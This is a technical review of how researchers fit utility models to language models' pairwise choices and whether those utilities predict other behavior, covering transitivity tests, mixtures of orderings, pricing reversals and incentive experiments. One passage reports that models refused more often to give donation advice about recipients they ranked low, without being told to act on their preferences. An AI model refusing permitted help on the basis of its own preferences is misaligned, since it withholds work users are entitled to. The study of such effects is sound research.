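**Residuals by triple.** A residual is the observed share minus the fitted probability. For three options that the researcher asked about equally often, a Bradley-Terry fit leaves the same residual on all three pairs, going round from A over B to B over C to C over A. This is because each option's total wins must match, so an option that does better than predicted against one rival must do equally worse against the other. The residual is therefore a direct measure of how much the choices go round in a circle:

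| Case | Observed: A over B, B over C, C over A | Fitted | Residual | Misfit statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered applicants | 0.70, 0.60, 0.20 | 0.71, 0.61, 0.21 | −0.01 | 0.1 |
| Right winners, wrong probabilities | 0.95, 0.95, 0.45 | 0.68, 0.68, 0.18 | 0.27 | 128 |
| Cyclic applicants | 0.70, 0.60, 0.70 | 0.53, 0.43, 0.53 | 0.17 | 34 |
| Cycle at 0.9 | 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.40 | 221 |

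The second row has a larger residual than the third, even though the second row's majorities form an ordering and the third row's do not. A large residual shows that the scores don't describe the choices, but the researcher has to check the majorities to learn whether there is a cycle.

With more than three options, the residuals on a triple need not be equal, but their sum around the triple still shows where the choices are cyclic. Computing this sum requires data on all three pairs, and if a researcher samples 7% of the pairs at random, only about one triple in 2,700 will be complete. It is better to choose some triples deliberately, especially among options with similar scores and at the top of the ranking, and ask about every pair in them.

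To check calibration, the researcher groups unseen pairs by their fitted probability and looks at the observed shares in each group. Among pairs with a fitted probability near 0.8, the favored option should win about 80% of the time. This check detects scores that are too spread out or too bunched together, which accuracy doesn't measure. But errors within a group can cancel. If the data contained many cycles in which each option beat the next 90% of the time, the pairs in those cycles would all have fitted probabilities of 0.5. If the researcher also listed each pair in a random direction, the observed shares would average 0.5, and the calibration would look perfect. Measuring the error on each pair before averaging avoids this.

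**An unrestricted model.** The last column of the table compares the Bradley-Terry fit with a model that gives each pair its own probability, assuming 100 answers per pair. The statistic is again twice the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. Three probabilities minus two free scores leave one degree of freedom, so if the Bradley-Terry model were correct, the statistic would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time. Ten options would leave 36 degrees of freedom. Thresholds calculated this way become unreliable when there are few answers per pair or many probabilities are near 0 or 1. The researcher can then simulate answers from the fitted model, refit the model to each simulated data set, and count how often the statistic is at least as large as it was for the real data.

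An unrestricted model can't predict unseen pairs, so a fair comparison has to hold out some answers from each pair instead. With 20 answers per pair, the researcher can fit the utilities to ten of them, five in each presentation order, and predict the other ten. The unrestricted model's prediction is the share of the first ten answers that chose each option. If that share predicts better than the utilities, the language model has stable tendencies on particular pairs that the utilities miss. If the utilities predict better, the departures from them were mostly noise.

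The same split provides a benchmark for the 92%. Two halves of the data will disagree about the winner of some close pairs by chance alone, and no fitted ordering can be expected to predict those winners. If the halves agreed on 93% of winners, utilities that matched 92% would be nearly as good as possible. If they agreed on 99%, most of the misses would be due to the utility model rather than chance.

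Held-out accuracy is still worth reporting, preferably with its uncertainty. *Brief Explorations in LLM Value Rankings*, for example, fits a Bradley-Terry model 50 times, each time to a random 90% of the data, and tests it on the remaining 10% to get a range of accuracies.

Agreement between fitting methods is a weak check on a utility model, though researchers sometimes offer it as reassurance. Ameli and colleagues compared 30 versions of their ranking models on 1.4 million human votes for 129 chatbots. The top of the ranking was stable throughout, even though some versions predicted ties far worse than others. The high correlations that Mazeika and colleagues found between GPT-4o's utilities in seven languages and under several rewordings are a similarly weak check. Such results usefully show that the overall order is robust, but two fits can agree closely on the scores while both miss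 the same cycle.

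## One ordering with noise, or several orderings

A language model whose choices don't fit Bradley-Terry scores may still have a single ordering but be far less certain about some options than about others. Or it might switch between several orderings, as the adviser did with the meeting places. Chawla and colleagues argue for several orderings and try to recover them from the answers. They expect several because language models learn from text by millions of authors with incompatible values, and then from feedback by many annotators who may also disagree.

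### The strong-transitivity deficit

The study tested seven open-weight models, none larger than about 35 billion parameters, on four tasks with 50 items each. The models judged which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should sacrifice, which of two US cities had more people, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. The car question comes from the Moral Machine, an experiment that collected people's views on self-driving cars. Each model judged all 1,225 pairs in each task, in both orders and under four prompts. The prompts differed in wording and in whether they gave the model a role, such as professional comedian.

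To measure departures from strong stochastic transitivity, Chawla and colleagues rank the items by Borda score, the average share of choices that an item wins against the other 49. For every three items ranked in the order A, B, C, they then calculate

deficit = the larger of p(A,B) and p(B,C), minus p(A,C)

and count a negative result as zero. If p(A,B) is 0.7, p(B,C) is 0.6 and p(A,C) is 0.55, the deficit is 0.15. The average over all 19,600 triples is zero when the choice probabilities satisfy the strong condition throughout, because the Borda scores then agree with the majority ordering.

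Sampling error alone produces some deficit. To estimate how much, the researchers assumed that the probability of picking one item over another depends only on the gap between their Borda scores. They estimated this relationship with isotonic regression, which finds the non-decreasing curve closest to the observed shares. They then simulated 1,000 data sets from the curve, with as many answers per pair as in the real data, and compared the simulated deficits with the real one.

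The real deficit was significantly larger in nearly every case. Pooling answers from different prompts could have caused this, so Chawla and colleagues repeated the test within each of the eight combinations of prompt and order. The excess was significant at the 5% level in every combination they report. Its median ranged from 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, which is too small to matter in practice, to 0.092 for OLMo 3 7B on the Moral Machine.

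### What the deficit rules out

A Thurstone model satisfies the strong condition only if every option has the same amount of noise. Chawla and colleagues write that all random-utility models, including Thurstone's, satisfy it. They therefore go too far in concluding that no single utility function, however noisy, could produce these choices. The applicant with the half-page application and both rivals each had one fixed score, yet the three have a deficit of 0.31. Mazeika and colleagues, whose work Chawla and colleagues cite as an example of the single-ordering assumption, gave each outcome its own variance, so the test doesn't reject their model.

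Violations of the moderate condition would reject it. The published results include a column headed MST that contains a "multiplicative cycle residual", though readers could easily take the heading to mean moderate stochastic transitivity. Chawla and colleagues give no formula, but the name suggests that they multiply the three choice probabilities around a triple in each direction and compare the products. Luce's condition for the Bradley-Terry model is that these products are equal, which is much stricter than the moderate condition. The half-page example meets the moderate condition, yet its products differ by about 0.18.

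A majority cycle would be better evidence against a single ordering with normal noise. GPT-OSS 20B's choices among athlete, executive and old woman form such a cycle, if the pattern holds with more sampling, but Chawla and colleagues picked it as an illustration from 19,600 triples. They say they also computed the excess for the weak condition, but they don't include it in their table. Counts of weak and moderate violations within each prompt and order would be much better evidence about unequal noise than the strong-transitivity deficit is.

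The simulated benchmark is also an approximation. It relies on the Borda gap widening whenever the score gap does, which may not happen when a few options are far ahead of the rest. Suppose a Bradley-Terry chooser has 50 applicants, of whom 24 have a score of 0, 24 have a score of 0.2, one has 5 and one has 7. The chooser picks the best applicant over the second-best 88% of the time, but their Borda scores differ by only 0.02, since both almost always beat the other 48. An applicant with a score of 0.2 beats one with 0 only 55% of the time, although their Borda scores differ by 0.05. No non-decreasing curve can fit both pairs, so the benchmark excludes a chooser it is supposed to include. This may make false alarms more common, but that is hard to say without simulating answers from Bradley-Terry models and running the whole test on them.

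Bias from the letters that label the options is a more serious worry. The controls for prompt and order can't remove it, because each pair kept the same two letters in all eight combinations of prompt and order. Suppose a model's choices among the 50 jokes depend only on the letters, and it picks the joke with the earlier letter 60% of the time. Every pair then has a 60–40 split in a random direction that stays the same in all eight combinations. With many answers per pair, the average deficit is about 0.06, which is larger than most of the observed excesses. Real choices also depend on the jokes, and letters matter less when the choice is clear, so this bias probably explains only part of the excess.

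### Fitting several orderings at once

To recover the orderings, Chawla and colleagues fit a mixture of Bradley-Terry models. Each component of the mixture has its own score for every item, and each answer comes from one component drawn at random. They also allow for coin flips, because language models sometimes refuse to choose or say that they are picking at random. The choice probability is

p(A,B) = Σ w_k [α_k/2 + (1 − α_k) b_k(A,B)]

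Here w_k is the weight of component k, α_k is the share of its choices made by coin flip, and b_k(A,B) is the Bradley-Terry probability from its scores. The sum can have up to five components, and the fitting method favors fewer.

Chawla and colleagues summarise the weights as an effective number of components, e raised to the power −Σ w_k ln w_k. Three components count as 3 if their weights are equal and as fewer if they are not. The human answers to the Moral Machine split into components with weights of 59%, 26% and 15%, which gives an effective number of about 2.6.

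The table gives each language model's effective number, with the median excess deficit in parentheses. An asterisk marks a fit that failed the researchers' own convergence checks.

| Model | Jokes | Moral Machine | Populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2.0 (0.012) | 3.9 (0.026) | 2.2 (0.017) | 2.0 (0.019) |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 1.6* (0.024) | 4.9 (0.078) | 3.0 (0.017) | 4.1 (0.021) |
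| Gemma 4 31B | 3.1 (0.011) | 1.0 (0.033) | 1.0 (0.011) | 1.0 (0.031) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.0 (0.028) | 1.9 (0.086) | 1.0 (0.024) | 1.0 (0.041) |
| OLMo 3 7B | 3.5* (0.058) | 2.4 (0.092) | 4.9 (0.063) | 1.0 (0.077) |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 1.9 (0.038) | 2.8* (0.039) | 3.0 (0.030) | 4.5 (0.055) |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 1.0 (0.017) | 2.9 (0.086) | 1.1 (0.0002) | 3.0* (not reported) |

The Moral Machine gives the best case for reading components as values. The largest human component spares children and pregnant women and sacrifices executives and criminals. The 26% component does roughly the reverse, sparing doctors and executives. Gemma 4 31B has a single ordering that resembles the largest human component, with a rank correlation of 0.68. But the human answers came from different people, so it is unsurprising that they contain several orderings. Gemma 3 12B's two components resemble neither of these two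 human components, and Chawla and colleagues found them hard to interpret.

### Excess violations without extra components

Eight of the 28 fits have an effective number of components of 1.0, although all eight showed a significant excess deficit. A single Bradley-Terry component satisfies strong stochastic transitivity even with coin flips added, because the choice probability still rises with the score gap. The mixture model therefore explains none of the excess in these eight cases.

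Gemma 4 31B's excess on the Moral Machine was larger than GPT-OSS 20B's, yet Gemma's fit has one component and GPT-OSS's has nearly four. On half-lives, OLMo 3 7B had the largest excess of any model, but its fit also has one component. Something other than a mixture of orderings, such as unequal noise or the letter labels, must be able to produce these violations. It may also produce violations in the other 20 cases, so a large deficit is not evidence of several orderings.

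Some components may also come from pooling. Chawla and colleagues tested the deficit within each prompt and order, but they fitted the components to each pair's total wins across all prompts and orders. If a model ranks jokes one way when playing a comedian and another way when not, the totals combine two equally weighted orderings, even if the model has only one ordering under each prompt. GPT-OSS 20B's counts of 2.0 for jokes and half-lives are consistent with two equally weighted components, though other combinations of weights could give the same number. Fitting each prompt and order separately would show whether pooling produced the extra components.

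Factual questions can also produce more than one component. DeepSeek-R1 14B has one component that ranks Denver third among the 50 cities and another that ranks it 41st, while Denver is 19th in the country by census population. Chawla and colleagues reasonably call this confusion about particular items, but they read the same kind of result on moral questions as a plurality of values. The fit doesn't justify the different readings, since the moral components could equally reflect confusion about how to compare a doctor with a pregnant woman. The researchers also suggest that a single component on half-lives may reflect too little knowledge to produce competing answers, whereas a single component on populations is consistent with knowledge of the answer. Since the same number of components can be explained in such different ways, it is weak evidence of a model's knowledge or values.

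The counts near five are the least reliable. Since five was the maximum, a count of 4.9 means the fit used every component about equally and might have used more if allowed. Chawla and colleagues checked the method on simulated answers from one, two, three and five components, and recovery was worst with five. The fit still found the order of the scores, but it underestimated the share of coin flips and was less accurate about the minor components. They report good recovery for up to four components, although four isn't among the numbers they list. All the simulated answers came from the mixture model itself, so the checks don't show how many components the fit would find in a model with one ordering and unequal noise.

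### What the held-out gains show

The best evidence for the mixture comes from predicting pairs that the fit has not seen. Chawla and colleagues divided the pairs in each task into five groups, fitted the mixture to four of them and predicted the choice probabilities in the fifth. They measured the average squared error and repeated this until they had predicted every group. The mixture matched or beat a single Bradley-Terry model in most cases, both with and without coin flips. The gains were largest on half-lives and the Moral Machine. (They appear only in a graph, so their exact sizes are unavailable.)

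Predicting unseen pairs is a demanding test because extra parameters don't automatically help. With 50 items, the mixture has 254 free parameters, compared with 49 for a plain Bradley-Terry model. Letter bias can't explain the gains either, because the letters for each pair were random, so the bias on one pair carries no information about the next. The gains show that the choices contain regular patterns that a single set of Bradley-Terry scores misses.

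They don't show that the patterns are orderings, because the mixture was compared only with single Bradley-Terry models. A Thurstone model with free variances, which has 98 free parameters for 50 items, would be an obvious addition. In the half-page example, a mixture that follows the ordering ABC 60% of the time, CAB 31% and ACB 9% matches all three choice probabilities to within rounding. A mixture can therefore fit data well even when they come from one set of scores with unequal noise.

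The gains also don't match the component counts very closely. The mixture helps little on populations or jokes, even though four of the seven models have more than two effective components on populations and five have at least 1.6 on jokes. These counts don't fit Chawla and colleagues' explanation that the gains are small because those fits have nearly one component. Either the extra components are real but hardly affect predictions, or the fit is splitting up noise.

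Si used human data to make a more even comparison of two explanations for violations of strong transitivity: differences between people, and differences in how hard the options are to compare. For both choices between snacks and judgments of which images look alike, the explanation based on differences between people did better on Si's two criteria, accounting for more of the real data and ruling out more randomly generated data. Both data sets combine many people's choices, so this result doesn't carry over to a single language model. The same comparison would be worth running on Chawla and colleagues' choice probabilities.

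### Why separate answers can't settle it

Chawla and colleagues sampled each answer separately, so if a model switches between orderings, it may use one for A and B and another for B and C. The answers therefore provide only the choice probability for each pair, and very different choosers can have the same probabilities for every pair, as the coin-flipper and the chooser with two equally likely opposite orderings did. Si gives the corresponding example for people. If A gets 60% of the choices, everyone may be picking A 60% of the time, or 60% of people may always pick A and the rest always B.

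The problem also arises with uneven splits. Suppose one model follows the ordering ABC but flips a coin in 20% of its choices, so it picks the higher-ranked option 90% of the time. Another model follows ABC 90% of the time and CBA the other 10%. On every pair, it also picks the option that ABC ranks higher 90% of the time.

The same thing happens in the mixture model, whatever the scores are. If b is the Bradley-Terry probability of picking A over B, reversing the sign of every score changes it to 1 − b. Suppose a model uses the original scores with probability 1 − α/2 and the reversed scores with probability α/2. Then

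(1 − α/2)b + (α/2)(1 − b) = α/2 + (1 − α)b

The right-hand side is a single component that makes a share α of its choices by coin flip. One ordering with coin flips and two opposed orderings without them therefore give the same probabilities for every pair, so they can't be distinguished using separate answers, however many are collected. The fitting method will usually select the single ordering because it favors fewer components.

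*On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for almost all mixtures of two Bradley-Terry models without coin flips, the exact choice probabilities determine both sets of scores and the weights if there are five or more items. Four items aren't enough because the mixture has seven unknowns, three free scores in each set plus the weight, but the six pairs give only six probabilities. With five items, there are nine unknowns and ten probabilities.

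"Almost all" allows exceptions, such as the two opposed orderings, but they are as rare among all possible mixtures as the points on one line are within a square. They include the case that matters most here, where we are asking whether a second ordering exists at all. Near an exception, the exact probabilities still determine the components, but estimates from a realistic number of answers may not. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) reviews this work and notes that many other cases remain open.

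*Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) restates a theorem by Block and Marschak that drawing orderings at random is equivalent to adding noise to fixed scores, provided the noise may be correlated between options. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't separate correlated noise from multiple orderings. We can therefore say definitively whether a model has one noisy ordering or several only if we restrict the noise, limit the number of orderings, or collect a different kind of data.

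### Asking for all three comparisons in one sample

More informative data would include several choices made under the same ordering. Zhang and colleagues point out that many methods for recovering mixtures depend on having such groups of choices. The employer could try to get them by asking the model to compare A with B, B with C, and C with A in a single reply. If the model draws one ordering and follows it throughout the reply, its three answers never form a cycle. If it makes each choice independently, cycles appear at a rate that follows from the choice probabilities:

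| p(A,B), p(B,C), p(C,A) | Orderings that give these probabilities | Cycles if one ordering governs the reply | Cycles if the choices are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | ABC and CBA, half each | 0% | 25% |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | ABC 90%, CBA 10% | 0% | 9% |
| 2/3, 2/3, 2/3 | ABC, BCA and CAB, a third each | 0% | 33% |

Even the smallest of these differences is easy to detect. If 9% of replies contained cycles, the chance of seeing none in 50 replies would be less than 1%. The full pattern of answers also helps. In the second row, the model with two orderings reverses all three answers in 10% of replies, while independent errors would do so in 0.1%. Bradley-Terry components would also produce some cycles, because choices within a component are noisy, so the evidence for several orderings would be a cycle rate clearly below the rate expected from independent errors.

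Because a language model can read its earlier answers, after choosing A over B and B over C it may choose A over C only to be consistent. An absence of cycles would then show that the model can complete a ranking, not that it had one at the start.

When a model answers without reasoning first, two runs with the same prompt are identical, apart from small numerical differences, until the system draws the first token. The model therefore can't have settled on different orderings in the two runs before that point. Its later answers can follow a shared ordering only because the model reads what it has already written. A reasoning model, however, may adopt a point of view in its reasoning before it gives any answer.

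With a reasoning model, the employer could first ask the model to write down what matters in choosing an applicant, then copy that conversation three times and ask about a different pair in each copy. The three answers would share a starting point, but none could influence another. After repeating this with many freshly written starting points, the employer could compare how often three answers form a cycle when they share a starting point and when they are drawn at random from different ones. If cycles were much rarer among answers with a shared starting point, the written considerations would be giving the three choices a common ordering. Writing the considerations down may itself change the model's choices, so the employer should also check that the choice probabilities match those from the original prompt.

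Chawla and colleagues suggest checking their components against the topics in the models' reasoning or the models' internal activations. If the components on the Moral Machine are values, the models should tend to reason about vulnerability before making choices that fit one component, and about status before making choices that fit another.

### Response times in people

Psychologists can also measure how long each choice takes. People usually take longer and make more mistakes when they like the options almost equally, and Alós-Ferrer and colleagues use these two patterns to separate noise from cyclic preferences.

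They assume that on each occasion a person feels some strength of preference between A and B, positive when leaning towards A and negative when leaning towards B. A stronger preference in either direction leads to a faster choice. The person's underlying preference is the average strength, which can favor the option they choose less often. If the strength is about +1 on 60% of occasions and about −3 on the other 40%, the person usually picks A, but the average is −0.6, which favors B. Response times provide evidence of this, because the person is faster when choosing B.

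The method therefore infers a preference for A only if, for every time limit t, the person picks A within t seconds at least as often as B. Picking A within t seconds means that the strength was above some level c, and picking B within t seconds means that it was below −c. So strengths above c must be at least as common as strengths below −c, for every c. Adding this up over all c shows that the average strength can't be negative.

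Suppose the method finds strict preferences for A over B, B over C and C over A. Switching between utility functions can't explain this cycle. With switching, the average strength of preference for A over B would be A's average utility minus B's, so the cycle would require A's average utility to be greater than itself. Choice frequencies alone can't rule out switching, because orderings drawn at random can produce majority cycles.

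Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied the method to two existing experiments in which people chose repeatedly between lotteries. One participant picked a 41% chance of $400 over a 38% chance of $425 in 65% of trials, the $425 lottery over a 35% chance of $450 in 90%, and the $450 lottery over the $400 one in 60%. All three pairs met the response-time condition, so the researchers count this as a true cycle. Another participant had a similar majority cycle, but one pair failed the condition, so this cycle might have been noise.

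The researchers then looked at every loop of lotteries for which the method could establish all the preferences. On average, 19% of a participant's loops were cyclic in one experiment and 14% in the other. Of the loops whose majority choices were cyclic, 19% and 40%, respectively, passed the stricter test.

They conclude that no model with transitive preferences and noise can explain these cycles. That conclusion depends on the assumption that a faster choice means a stronger preference. If a person applies one rule quickly from habit and another slowly, the response times reflect practice as well as strength of preference. The theorem also assumes that choice frequencies and response-time distributions are known exactly, but participants in the second experiment saw each pair only 20 times. A 60% majority is 12 choices out of 20, so some apparent cycles may be sampling error.

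The method doesn't transfer directly to language models. A standard model does about the same amount of computation for every token, however close the choice is, so the time it takes to produce a one-token answer doesn't indicate how strong a preference is. For reasoning models, the length of the reasoning might be a substitute, but researchers would first have to show that it increases when a choice is close, and not simply when the options take more words to describe.

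## Whether fitted utilities predict anything beyond the fitted choices

If a utility function predicts a model's unseen choices, the model answers one kind of question in an orderly way. Calling the scores the model's preferences implies more. We expect someone who prefers Lisbon to Oslo to pay more for a trip to Lisbon, make more effort to get there, and give the same answer when a friend words the question differently. In similar tests of language models so far, measured preferences predict which option a model picks or recommends much better than how well the model performs.

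### Choosing, ranking and pricing

Ratings calculated from a model's pairwise choices can agree closely with a ranking it gives directly. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, had five unnamed frontier models choose between 72 possible donation recipients, in all 2,556 pairs, and calculated ratings from the choices. They also had each model rank 36 of the recipients in a single reply. The rank correlation between the ratings and the direct ranking was 0.91 or 0.92 for every model.

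Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, measured in dollars how much more a model prefers one option to another, which neither of the previous questions measures. They gave six models a short description of a customer and asked two kinds of question about flights, apartments and hotel rooms. In the first, they asked for the most the customer would pay for a single item. In the second, they showed two items with their prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the customer indifferent between them.

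A model's separate valuations of two offers should agree with its direct comparison of them. Suppose a model says that a customer would pay up to $400 for a morning flight and $300 for an evening one, and the tickets cost $350 and $280. The morning flight leaves the customer $50 better off and the evening flight $20. When the model compares the two offers directly, it should therefore say that the evening flight would have to be $30 cheaper to be equally good.

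Ford and colleagues used three customer descriptions in each market, which made nine sets of questions. They asked each model 300 questions 15 times and averaged the answers. For each set, they fitted the utility function that best reproduced the averages. They let each item have any value and assumed only that each extra dollar of price lowers utility by a dollar.

For five of the six models, no utility function fitted any of the nine sets, even after allowing for sampling error. For Qwen 3.6 27B, the test ruled out a utility function in four of the nine sets. The table gives the typical error of the best fit as a share of the listed prices. The last two columns cover 48 pairs of offers. For each pair, Ford and colleagues compared the direct answer with the one implied by the maximum prices for the two offers.

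| Model | Error: flights | Error: apartments | Error: hotels | Significant disagreements | Clear reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% | 41 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% | 37 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% | 40 | 1 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% | 31 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% | 42 | 5 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% | 20 | 1 |

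Qwen failed the fewest tests but had the largest error on hotels, so its answers were probably too variable for the tests to detect much. Errors on hotels may be high partly because there were only three hotel rooms, so three utilities had to reproduce 23 averages, whereas the flights had 19 utilities for 38 averages.

The two methods disagree mostly about amounts. Clear reversals, where they favor opposite offers by more than sampling error can explain, occurred in at most six of the 48 pairs. The models were estimating what a customer would pay, so the results don't directly concern the models' own preferences. Ford and colleagues have no human answers for comparison, and they acknowledge that people's stated prices depend on framing too.

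Gambles show a clearer conflict in how options are ranked. For example, an 80% chance of $5 and a 25% chance of $16 are each worth $4 on average. In the 1970s, psychologists found that people often choose the safer gamble in such a pair but set a higher selling price on the riskier one. A preregistered experiment with Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5 found the same pattern. It used 28 pairs of gambles, a new conversation for every question and ten samples of each answer.

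Let c be the share of choices that go to the safer gamble, and v the share of price comparisons in which the safer gamble gets the higher price. If we match choices with prices at random, they disagree at a rate of

c(1 − v) + (1 − c)v

The average rate was 48.4% at the models' lowest reasoning settings. Of this, 38.9 points came from choosing the safer gamble while pricing the riskier one higher, and 9.5 points came from the opposite. A model that chose and priced at random would score 50%, but its answers would split evenly between the two terms. The difference between the terms is c − v, so the models chose the safer gamble about 29 percentage points more often than they priced it higher. At the highest reasoning settings, the rate fell to 30.7% and the difference to 20 points.

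The models rarely contradicted themselves when one gamble was plainly better, so they could compare gambles. Perhaps they focused on the chance of winning when choosing and on the prize when setting a price. The models may also have recognized a famous experiment and reproduced its result.

These reversals look like a cycle. Suppose a model prices the safer gamble at $4 and the riskier one at $6, but chooses the safer one. If the prices mark indifference, the model prefers the safer gamble to the riskier one, values the riskier one the same as $6, prefers $6 to $4, and values $4 the same as the safer gamble. If the prices don't mark indifference, the model's preferences need not be cyclic. A utility function fitted only to the choices could fit them perfectly without revealing that they conflict with the prices.

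A model's answers to direct questions can also contradict its choices. Mazeika and colleagues note that GPT-4o may deny valuing one country's people above another's when asked, even though its choices between outcomes imply that it does.

### Preferred outcomes as incentives

If a model prefers an outcome the way people do, it might work harder to bring that outcome about. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, released in June 2026, reports the most direct test of this. The researchers used Mazeika and colleagues' method to fit utilities to seven models' choices in four domains. Three domains involved saving different numbers of followers of various religions, citizens of various countries, or animals of various species. The fourth was political policies. The 28 fits predicted held-out choices with an average accuracy of 94.4% and a minimum of 88.9%.

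The same models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese for a supposed competition. Each prompt included a promise that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. For each comparison, a model wrote one text for an outcome in the top third of its ranking and another for an outcome in the bottom third. Three language models judged which text was better without seeing the promised outcomes.

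Over 8,400 such comparisons, the preferred outcome made almost no difference. The researchers also changed other parts of the prompt to check that the models could write better or worse and that the judges would notice:

| Difference between the two prompts | How often the text from the prompt with this feature won | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| A preferred outcome instead of a low-ranked one | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
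| An added plea to do well | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| Calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| A harmful outcome instead of none | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The plea produced a significant improvement in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, while the preferred outcome produced one in none of them. Larger gaps in utility didn't help, and neither did letting the models reason before writing their essays. The prospect of saving 1,000 human lives produced no better work than a competition with nothing at stake.

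The lack of a significant result in any of the 28 combinations is limited evidence against an effect. Each combination had 300 comparisons, and after the correction for multiple tests, the preferred side had to win about 59% of them to count as significant. The overall figure is better evidence because it makes an average advantage of more than about four points unlikely, compared with 27 points for the plea. A small effect is still possible, especially for grant abstracts, where the preferred side won 53.8% of the time.

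The models wrote worse when winning would fund something harmful, which complicates the conclusion. The researchers chose outcomes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so the worse writing may be a partial refusal. But in three of the four domains, even the low-ranked outcomes saved lives, so the main test mostly compared good outcomes with better ones. A model might care whether an outcome is good or harmful without working harder for the better of two good ones.

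### Where preferences do affect behavior

Preferences have a clearer effect when the task itself involves a choice. When Slama and colleagues asked the five models which recipient a user should donate to, the resulting order had a rank correlation of 0.94 to 0.98 with the models' own preferences. This agreement is unsurprising because the question is so close to the original one. The refusals are more informative. The models refused more often to advise on recipients they ranked low, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83, although nobody had told them to act on their preferences.

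The effect nearly disappeared when Slama and colleagues told the models that correct answers to reading questions would earn money for a given recipient. Two models did slightly better for recipients they preferred, one did slightly worse, and two showed no clear difference. In one of the two that did better, accuracy was 88.9% for the least preferred recipients and 89.5% for the most preferred. Longer tasks with software tools showed no effect, but they covered only ten recipients per model, so a small effect could have gone undetected.

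Mazeika and colleagues had earlier found that fitted utilities also predict answers in a model's own words. They asked questions such as which painting in a Boston museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. That would be far above chance with ten paintings to choose from. However, a model may pick a painting in both kinds of question just because it is famous. The models also didn't have to give anything up for their choice.

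Mazeika and colleagues also showed that larger models value a gamble at close to the average utility of its possible outcomes, and that they tend to value situations that make good outcomes likely. Both results extend the utilities to new kinds of options, but both still come from either-or questions.

Preferences can influence answers that are supposed to be random. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) had models rate 100 leisure activities from 0 to 100. In separate conversations, the models had to pick one of two activities at random for a group of friends. GPT-5.5's ratings correlated at 0.82 with how often it picked each activity. Giving it a clock as a source of randomness lowered the correlation only to 0.53, because the model often read the time before setting the rule for turning it into a choice. A coin-flip tool lowered it to 0.14. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8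 showed no bias at their maximum reasoning setting. Betley and colleagues couldn't rule out that the ratings reflect a model's estimate of what is good for the user.

The same study contains the best evidence so far that preferences affect effort. Betley and colleagues told models to send bitcoin to various recipients with a tool that always failed, and counted the attempts. The models tried more often for recipients they had rated highly, with correlations of 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. With only about 16 recipients, a correlation has to reach roughly 0.5 to be statistically significant, so only Claude's is clearly significant. The finding is compatible with the writing experiment, because trying more times is different from doing better work. The two studies also measured preferences differently, one with ratings and the other with utilities fitted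 to choices.

### Stability across tasks and formats

Changing the answer format can change the scores while preserving their general order. In one experiment, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose which task to work on from pairs drawn from a list of twelve. Ten were Claude Opus 4's five most preferred and five least preferred tasks, taken from Anthropic's report on its Claude 4 models. The other two were "Do nothing" and "Do anything you like". The models answered either in free text or in a fixed format that forced a choice, and the analysis fitted Bradley-Terry scores with "Do nothing" set to zero.

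Each task's score had the same sign for both models and in both formats, so the same tasks ranked above doing nothing in every case. This was an easy test, because the list contrasted writing a poem with tasks like making a deadly virus. The sizes of the scores differed considerably between formats. Bradley-Terry scores spread out when a model chooses more decisively, so part of the difference may reflect decisiveness rather than a change in its preferences. If so, one set of scores should be roughly a multiple of the other.

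The experiment also offered the models sequences of two tasks. The score of a sequence generally rose with the sum of its tasks' scores, but Haiku's score for "Do nothing" was lower than its scores for many single tasks and higher than its scores for sequences of those same tasks. Scores for single tasks therefore poorly predict how much work the model would choose to take on.

*Task Preferences* summarizes a section of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's report on the model's safety and abilities. Anthropic had models choose between pairs of tasks from a set of 3,600. The best predictors of a model's choices were how helpful, harmless and difficult the tasks were. Mythos Preview's choices correlated more strongly with difficulty than those of any other model tested, and it was the first model to significantly prefer tasks that allow more autonomy. For Claude Sonnet 5,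 Anthropic reported no aversion to tasks that users present coldly or contemptuously.

Relating choices to task properties such as difficulty allows a better test of stability, because a stable preference for difficult tasks should predict choices between new tasks in a new format. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* describes a similar test for probes of a model's internal activations. A probe might seem to detect preference when it only detects that a task involves mathematics, which the model prefers. If a change of context makes the model prefer other tasks, only a probe that detects preference should still predict its choices.

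Medical decisions give mixed results. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) had models estimate the probability of an illness and then diagnose it, rule it out or defer the decision. They used these responses to estimate the penalty each model implicitly assigned to a missed illness, a false alarm and a deferral. The fitted penalties matched 61% to 82% of the decisions, depending on the model, whereas the penalties that models reported when asked matched 24% to 60%. The fitted penalties had an advantage because they were estimated from the same decisions they were compared with.

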